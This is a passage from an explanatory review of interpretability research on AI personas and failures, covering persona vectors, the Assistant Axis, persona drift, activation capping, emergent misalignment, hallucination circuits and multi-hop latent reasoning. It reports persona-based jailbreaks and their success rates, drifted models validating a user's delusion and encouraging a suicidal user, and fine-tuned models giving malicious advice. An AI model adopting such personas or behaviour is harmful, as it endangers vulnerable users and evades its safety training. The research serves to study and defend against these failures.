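A planned rhyme is a single target, usually less than a line away. A plan to fix a bug in a program, for instance, would contain several ordered goals that depend on one another, and the model would have to revise the rest if one step failed. To extend the two conditions to such a plan, an experiment would have to show that changing the representation of a later step makes the model take different earlier steps to reach it. None of the experiments on couplets, articles and single choices tests this. When Claude Opus 4.5 silently worked out the sum, going from 21 to 42 to 49, each step depended on the one before, but no later goal influenced the earlier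 steps.

Maar and colleagues point to an effect that spans more text. In experiments from 2023, models that researchers had biased towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations that rationalised it, so the answer influenced many sentences before the model stated it. But if the bias comes from the prompt, the model can attend to it at every token and doesn't have to keep a plan in its activations. The same is true of written reasoning, because the model can attend to earlier steps as it writes later ones.

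Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan far ahead. A model that fails to predict "an" still gets it from the training text and can then predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. They did not test this. They also found that planning improved with size, and that forward planning developed before backward planning, so results from models with up to 14 billion parameters are a poor guide to much larger ones.

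Finding a longer plan would also require a different starting point for the attribution graph. For a couplet, researchers trace back from the rhyme word, but a hidden goal may never produce a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from a direction that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find that direction and show that it affects what the model does.

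## How a persona is represented, and how it drifts

A persona can shape everything a model writes in a conversation. Research on personas covers traits, roles and the default assistant persona. A trait is a single disposition, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A role is a character that someone asks the model to play, such as a librarian or a ghost, and it usually combines several traits. The default assistant persona is the character a model displays when nobody has given it a role. Developers shape it in post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text learns to answer questions and follow instructions.

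### A vector for each trait

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space for traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) use the same method in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They instruct a model to show a trait, then instruct it not to. They average each response's activations over all its tokens at one layer, then take the difference between the means of the two sets of responses. Averaging over tokens reduces the effect of individual words and keeps what they have in common.

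Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts) from two small open models, and in supplementary tests for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that these vectors predicted how a model's character changed when researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small, narrow dataset), and that steering along the vectors controlled the change. They explain that this can work because fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant vector b to the residual stream on every input. If b = αv, fine-tuning is the same operation as steering along v with strength α.

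A model can shift along a persona vector without acquiring the trait the vector is named after. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), fine-tuning on human answers moved a model 2.4 standard deviations towards "impolite", 2.1 towards "apathetic" and 1.5 towards "evil". The paper treats these names as labels for measurements, not as psychological assessments of the model. Blunter answers might produce all three shifts without any malice.

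The directions seem to exist well before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from very early stages of pretraining can already steer the finished chat model, and that their effect grows as training continues.

Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 with it. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 with it. Both models showed the same six natural traits in conversations with patients, including empathy and trustworthiness. A psychologist who had not seen the results had marked all six as desirable. Steering had the largest effect on traits that the models don't show by default, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect,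 because a trait that already scores 95 cannot gain more than 5.

The recipe can also fail for a trait the model is able to represent. gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil responses, so the researchers had nothing to average. They took the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model instead, and it worked on the original.

### Mapping 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to roles in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, they used five instructions telling the model to play the role and combined them with 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether each response fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. For each role, the researchers then averaged the activations from full and partial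 performances separately, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

They analysed these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most and ranks them by the amount of variation. Four components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component ordered the roles in almost the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other. Later components differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collectives such as "swarm" and "hive" to individuals such as "teenager", but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

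The default assistant is almost at the end of the first component. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it is only 0.03 from the edge. On the next nine components it is near the middle, at least 0.27 from either edge. Lu and colleagues therefore defined a direction for it without using the components:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

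At the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first component is above 0.71 in every model. The angle between them is therefore less than about 45 degrees, which is very close for a space with thousands of dimensions. Both directions worked equally well for interventions, but Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means because the first component may represent something else in another model.

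They also looked for the axis in models without post-training. In the base version of Gemma, the components were nearly identical to those of the chat version, but some of the similarity may come from the text, because the chat version had written the responses used to test both. A steering test gave more convincing evidence. When they steered base models towards the assistant end of the axis and had them complete "My job is to", the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters already represented in the base model.

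### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Models often keep their identity when they play a role close to the assistant. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma usually took on nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose whatever role they were given.

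Steering towards the assistant made models harder to manipulate. The researchers tested this with 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, which told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, the jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the harmful questions alone. Steering towards the assistant lowered the jailbreak success rate considerably, mostly because the models redirected the request to something harmless. Steering away raised it only slightly.

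### Which conversations cause drift

To study persona drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with three target models. They measured the projection of each response's average activation onto the Assistant Axis. All three target models stayed in their usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from the assistant end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

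Projections were typically low after users pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what its experience was like, requested prose in a particular voice, or confided something painful. High projections typically followed requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations.

The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. So the model's position seems to depend more on the current message than on its position a turn earlier. If so, much of what looks like gradual drift comes from gradual changes in the user's messages. Researchers could test this by inserting the same message early and late in a conversation and comparing the projections onto the axis.

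In one conversation, Qwen also returned to the assistant persona. A jailbreak had made it play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection rose back into the assistant range. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

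Models may be more prone to persona drift in long coding sessions than in short ones. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in sessions as coding agents. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the session's history with a summary did not reliably reset them, but a single reminder largely restored the assistant's usual manner. The benchmark scored behaviour, so it does not show whether these models moved along an Assistant Axis. Li and colleagues found that roles set by an instruction at the start of a conversation fade within a few turns as the model's attention to the instruction weakens, and they proposed this weakening as the cause. The effect of the reminder fits that explanation.

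### From drift to harmful replies

Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the assistant makes harmful replies more likely. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first response was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful answers very rarely followed responses near the assistant end. Distance accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variance, so most of the differences between roles have other causes. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

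Drift can do harm even without a jailbreak. In one simulated conversation, the user came to believe they were awakening an AI, and Qwen went from answering cautiously to telling them they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user who hinted at suicide.

Activation capping is meant to prevent this. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

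h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases.

The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of the model. Harmful replies to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, though Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. When the researchers replayed the two conversations above with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama recognised signs of serious distress.

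Most of the jailbreaks worked to begin with, so many still succeed after a 60 per cent reduction. The researchers chose the settings by comparing many combinations on the same tests, so the result may look somewhat better than it would on new tests. They also set τ at about the average for ordinary assistant responses, so capping changes many normal activations that fall below it as well as those that have drifted.

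### Persona features after narrow training

Training can change a persona more lastingly than a conversation can. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to all sorts of questions after they fine-tuned it on code with security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training on bad advice about a single subject, such as health. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

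Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment to compare the average activation of each of an SAE's 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. They then steered with the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most and kept the ten with the strongest effect. The strongest is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that assign a persona, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

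Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Activating a bad character makes the bad advice in the fine-tuning data more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, along with its other behaviour. The ten features represent more than one character, and several represent sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

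The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, a level at which the researchers' tests found no misalignment. Misalignment was easy to reverse. The misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent after 35 training steps on secure code, and to 0.5 per cent after 35 steps on good health advice. Some other bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

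In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described the features that had decreased most. One of them is most active on the token that opens each of the assistant's messages. Restoring this feature brought misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. But suppressing features of this kind in the original model often caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

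In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Only a fifth of their candidate features could cause misalignment. Random features that had also increased during fine-tuning almost never did, so the effect is not a general result of steering too hard. However, a feature's ability to cause misalignment did not predict how well subtracting it removed misalignment.

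If fine-tuning only added a constant vector, all of a model's personas would shift by the same amount. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests this by recording a Qwen3 model's activations for many personas and estimating how many dimensions they effectively use:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Ten components with equal variance give a ratio of 10, and a single component with all the variance gives 1. The ratio was lower in the model fine-tuned on insecure code, especially near the output. Moving every persona by the same vector would have left the ratio unchanged, so a single shift does not describe the final result, in which the personas also became less distinct. A constant shift in an early layer could still have uneven effects in later layers.

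### How a persona changes an answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traces how a role affects one answer. Researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It gave the correct answer, 3√3, when it had no role or was told it was a graduate student.

In the attribution graph, features for "preschool student" activate features for children of that age, although the prompt does not mention age. The age features activate features for role-playing as a child, which strengthen "I don't know". A feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributes. It is active for the graduate student too, so it does not prevent an answer by itself. It is inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschool student answers. When the researchers activated it on that question, the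 preschool student became more likely to refuse to answer. The persona and the difficulty of the problem thus combine as if the model refused when their combined effect passed a threshold, though the experiment did not establish that the model uses one.

Strengthening a single feature for a child speaking made the model claim to be five years old without being told to play a child. Anthropic presents this as a preliminary study of one graph, but it shows that a persona can work as an ordinary input to a circuit and block an answer the model would otherwise give.

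### Reading the assistant's view

Post-training also changes what a model represents while it reads, so some of the assistant's reaction is present before its turn begins. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. Before the user's message ends, the J-lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model. When the dose is 1,000 mg, it shows "safe". In the base model, it shows words like "pain" and "now" for both doses. In nine prompts that mentioned a recent death, words of sympathy also appeared more strongly in the post-trained model during the user's message, although both models expressed sympathy in their replies.

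When Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays another character, the lens often shows "fictional" or "disclaimer" at the start of its turn. The same words appear in conversations where the assistant's character has drifted. Another model wrote those conversations, so they show that Sonnet 4.5 represents such text as out of character, but not whether it would represent its own drift that way. Representing an objection also may not change what the model writes. When researchers began the model's answer in a way that went against its preference, the lens showed "BUT", yet the model went on to argue for that answer in 88 per cent of cases.

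Character is hard to study one token at a time, because a long response can have thousands of active features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes turn-averaged SAEs, which use the average activation over a whole message:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

If 50 features are active per token, an ordinary SAE gives 25,000 activations to interpret for a 500-token message, while a turn-averaged SAE gives 50. In one test, a model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features represented digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature represented wrong answers to number puzzles.

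A judge model chose the turn-averaged features as the better description of a message 77 per cent of the time. But they were less useful for identifying the message among a set of ten, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent. An average also cannot show where in the message something happened, so a brief lapse in character could be missed in a long reply.

### Is a persona a direction?

The Assistant Axis captures only part of the difference between roles. Gemma needs four principal components to explain 70 per cent of the variance between role averages. Principal components come in decreasing order, so the first must explain at least 17.5 per cent and less than 70. For Llama, which needs 19 components, the lower limit is only 3.7 per cent. In ordinary chat responses, all the components of persona space together explained 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations, though a small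 part of an activation can still have a large effect, as the J-space showed.

Studies disagree about how separately models represent personality traits. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found several nearly perpendicular directions for the five main traits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found overlaps, for example between agreeableness and openness, and forcing the directions to be perpendicular made steering much weaker. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards "nervous" also made it more careless, but by a smaller amount. The overlaps may follow the same pattern as people's impressions of one another. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that the two main axes among a model's trait directions match warmth and competence, which also organise those impressions.

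Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured the same thing in behaviour. They increased 24 traits one at a time, using instructions, examples or training, and scored the models on all the others. The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the target. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

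The side effects were often one-sided. How much fine-tuning on one trait changed another only weakly predicted the effect in the other direction (a correlation of 0.18). Overlap between the two traits' directions cannot explain this on its own, because cosine similarity is symmetric. Some changes also occurred whichever trait the researchers targeted, and these moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its base model. Traits are therefore separate enough to steer, but changing one usually changes others.

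A role may also add to the assistant rather than replace it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared SAE features in Gemma-3-4B when it answered as itself, played four roles, or wrote stories. A feature for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the assistant and every role, including a dog. All the user messages were emotional, which could explain this. But a feature for being an artificial intelligence or language model was also active in 47 to 99 per cent of samples, depending on the role. Most of the assistant's features were nearly absent when the model wrote stories.

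Playing a role activated additional features for tone and subject matter. It also brought on an immersed state, in which the model speaks as the character instead of describing it. One feature for this state was active in 4 per cent of samples for the assistant, 45 per cent for an English teacher and nearly all for the other three roles. When the user expressed stress, the feature was active in 23 per cent of the assistant's samples, and the assistant sometimes answered with stage directions. Gemma entered the state at once, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. A lower projection on the Assistant Axis therefore does not show by itself whether the assistant features are weaker, the immersion is stronger, or both.

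### Does the axis cause stability?

The best evidence that the axis helps keep a model in character comes from interventions. Steering towards the assistant and capping the projection both reduced harmful replies, and capping did so without an overall loss of ability. Changing the projection should not have had this effect if it only reflected what the model was doing.

But steering away from the assistant increased harmful replies only slightly, and the angel character behaves well despite being far from the assistant. OpenAI found the same asymmetry with its assistant features. Restoring them removed misalignment, but suppressing them often did little to cause it. In both cases, a strong representation of the assistant seems to block bad behaviour, while a weak one seems to allow it without producing it. When that representation is weak, the model's behaviour depends on the role, the user's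 messages and features such as the toxic persona.

Lu and colleagues say that their assumption of a linear direction for the assistant is probably flawed, and that parts of the persona may be stored in the model's weights without appearing in its activations. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the alternative that a persona is a region of persona space that the model tends to return to. Qwen's recovery from the jailbreak fits this idea, but Qwen could also have recovered simply because it was asked ordinary questions and responds to the latest message.

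The success of capping also doesn't show what made the uncapped conversations go wrong. A distressed message could lower the projection and separately make a harmful reply more likely through other features. Even then, capping would help if a high projection blocks harmful replies whatever their cause.

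## Failures in ordinary use: features that misfire, compete or act too late

A language model can go wrong even when no one changes its activations. Examples include persona drift, binding errors, limits on how many concepts fit in the J-space, and false answers that get past the circuit meant to prevent them.

### A familiar name and a false answer

Outside a conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It has no information about anyone by that name, but a sentence like this nearly always continues with a sport, so a guess is a reasonable prediction. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and responds that it can't find a record of him.

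Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant turn this group on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers inhibit the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

A made-up calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the "can't answer" features have a default strength of 3, known-name features of strength k reduce this to 3 − k, and the model names a sport if the result is below 1. The model declines for Batkin, where k is 0, and answers for Jordan, where k is 3. It also answers for a name with a k of 2.5, even if it can't recall the right sport, because the calculation doesn't include whether it can.

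Something like this happened when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, the model said it could not confidently name one. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson.

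The researchers then changed these features directly:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthened "known answer" | Named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Batson | Strengthened "known answer" | Gave a false answer |
| Karpathy | Inhibited "known answer" | Eventually declined to answer |
| Jordan | Inhibited "known answer" | Sometimes gave words like "Underspecified" |
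| Jordan | Strengthened "unknown name" | Did not decline |

The last result does not fit the account, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy result is the most relevant to ordinary use because the error occurred naturally, but it is a single case.

The circuit is probably not unique to Claude. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* notes that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in that model and confirmed their effects with interventions. It also gives an example of a different kind of error, in which Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when answering in Arabic. A model that has learned a wrong fact can give a false answer even if its known-name features work perfectly.

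Competition between features can also delay a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), features that favour grammar and consistency can push a model to finish its sentence before it refuses.

### When the first step comes too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Suppose it can retrieve facts about Lennon's family only in layers 8 to 16. If it doesn't identify Lennon until layer 20, it can't then find his wife, because an activation passes through the layers only once. The model may then fail even though it can answer each half of the question separately. Writing "John Lennon" first avoids the problem, because the name then enters the model at the first layer.

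In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this failure in six Llama and Pythia models. To find out when a model had identified Lennon, they copied its activations into a separate prompt that made the model describe what the activations contained. Lennon typically appeared in early layers at the end of the song title, and Yoko Ono appeared later, at the last word of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it knew both facts but failed to combine them. But only four of the six models showed such a delay, and in one of those it was just 0.2 layers.

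The researchers then copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, so that they passed through the layers in between again. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token. They counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so some successes may be luck, and nobody would know in advance which pair to use. Still, the result suggests that many of these failures happen because the right information arrives after the layers that could use it.

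The order of steps is less clear in longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same decoding method to questions with up to four steps. With two steps, the intermediate name came first, as Biran and colleagues had found. With four steps, the final answer could be decoded in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate name at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. If so, a model can fail by recalling too little or selecting the wrong fact, as well as by completing a step too late.

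### Facts learned separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. For example, a model learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing, and was then asked where Russ's spouse was born. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training data included the combined answer for 450 other couples.

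Late resolution can't fully explain this. If models stored facts at random depths, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed.

Models did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Llama 3 8B also had some success with one invented fact and one real one. For example, after learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, it could sometimes name the language's creator. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly and recalled the real fact about 65 per cent of the time, so it combined the facts in a little under a third of the cases where it could have.

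Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents Hay differently in the two steps. Learning whom Russ married produces a representation suited to writing the word "Hay", but that representation may not work as an input for looking up Hay's birthplace.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related mismatch in an 8-layer network trained on artificial facts. The network could combine two facts only if the second had been used as a second step in training. When a question involves a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it to the output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact, as a two-step question requires. This may explain why Balesni and colleagues got better results with real facts, since ordinary text probably uses many of them as second steps.

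Looping, which sends the activations through the same layers twice, largely solved the problem in this small network. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that looping was not enough when the intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-step training question. Two variants of a new design that passes this entity to the second loop as a token embedding answered such questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the design improved at first and then got worse, although it still recalled both facts.

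In ordinary pretraining, the ability to answer two-step questions seems to develop late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that, among the models it compared, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent accuracy on a simple two-step question about birth years. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

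### What newer models can do

The largest models are much better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The questions were designed so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, the models scored:

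| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance with four steps. The figures for Gemini are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have been hidden.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46 per cent on two-step questions and 18 per cent on three-step questions. Filler gives a model more positions to compute in, but it doesn't let a late layer pass its result back to an early one. The improvement therefore suggests that running out of layers is not the only limit.

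Retrieving facts seems to cause much of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly and four-step questions more than 75 per cent of the time. With the tables available, the model can find each step by matching text.

GPT-6 Astra can handle longer chains. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one a city's airport is named after. Each row below identifies the city less directly than the row above:

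| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 to 50 attempts at one question, so small differences mean little. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suggests that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, which would directly address late resolution. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than looping. This comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the two models differ in many ways.

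Tests of reasoning without written steps can also measure different things. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates questions by how long they take a person. Subramani cites early indications that Astra can solve problems that take a person 30 minutes without writing out steps, compared with two to three minutes for earlier models. Yet Astra still fails some questions that require linking several facts, which a well-informed person could answer in under two minutes.

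### Answers that change from run to run

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate this inconsistency from consistent mistakes:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. One version of the measure treats each answer as a list of probabilities. If y is the right answer, f is the answer on one run and f̄ is the average over runs, then

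average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²

Suppose the options are A, B and C, and A is right. An answer of A is then (1, 0, 0). If four runs give A, A, A and B, the average is (0.75, 0.25, 0), so bias² is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The three right answers have an error of 0 and the wrong one an error of 2, which makes the average error 0.5. The remaining 0.375 is variance. Other sets of answers give:

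| Four answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, B, B, B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, B, B | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| A, A, B, C | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Error-incoherence measures variance as a share of error, which is why the most accurate model in the table has the highest value. It also differs from coherence within a text, since all four answers could be fluent, relevant and internally consistent.

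Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Across science exams, programming tasks and AI safety questions, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate.

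Raising the reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so the link between longer reasoning and inconsistency may not be causal. A model may simply reason for longer when an attempt is already going wrong.

The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the results were noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

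Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. If a model's answers follow the pattern A, A, B, C, averaging five independent runs cuts the variance from 0.625 to 0.125 and error-incoherence from 0.63 to 0.25. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini, but pointed out that an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues measured behaviour and did not investigate what causes the inconsistency inside the model. The inconsistency has no established link to the feature-level failures above. A known-name circuit that misfires could produce the same false paper title every time, which would count as bias, or a different one on each run, which would count as variance. Researchers could test for a link by recording the known-answer features over many attempts at the same question and checking whether their strength predicts which attempts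 go wrong.

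## Why strong steering makes a model incoherent

As researchers steer a language model more strongly towards a concept, its text shows more of the concept and then breaks down. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model steered towards terms for scientific testing kept repeating "the determination of the method for". In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B produced repeated markers or nearly empty replies under strong steering. Steering can also have unreliable effects at moderate strength, but that is a separate problem.

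### The usual curve

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Another model scored the responses out of 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. The trait score typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at high strengths.

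Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found that the effect levels off instead of falling, but they measured it without generating any text. For each question, they took one prewritten answer that shows the concept (A₊) and one that shows its opposite (A₋), and calculated how probable each was under steering:

preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

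Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 before steering, and 0.02 and 0.001 after it. Preference increases because the ratio between them rises from 2 to 20, but utility decreases because their total falls from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference at first grew in proportion to steering strength and eventually flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

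The two results are compatible. A positive restaurant review can stay more probable than a negative one even when the model can no longer write either, and a judge who reads the output will find little of the trait. However, utility is an imperfect measure of coherence because it counts only two particular answers, so it also falls if steering makes the model write a different answer that is fluent and on topic.

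### Which behaviours suffer most

Across all their trials, Bas and Novak found an average coherence score of 49.3 with steering and about 88 with written instructions. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models given written instructions. These averages may include trials at steering strengths well above the best one, so they don't show how coherent carefully tuned steering can be.

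The effect on the trait itself varied by category:

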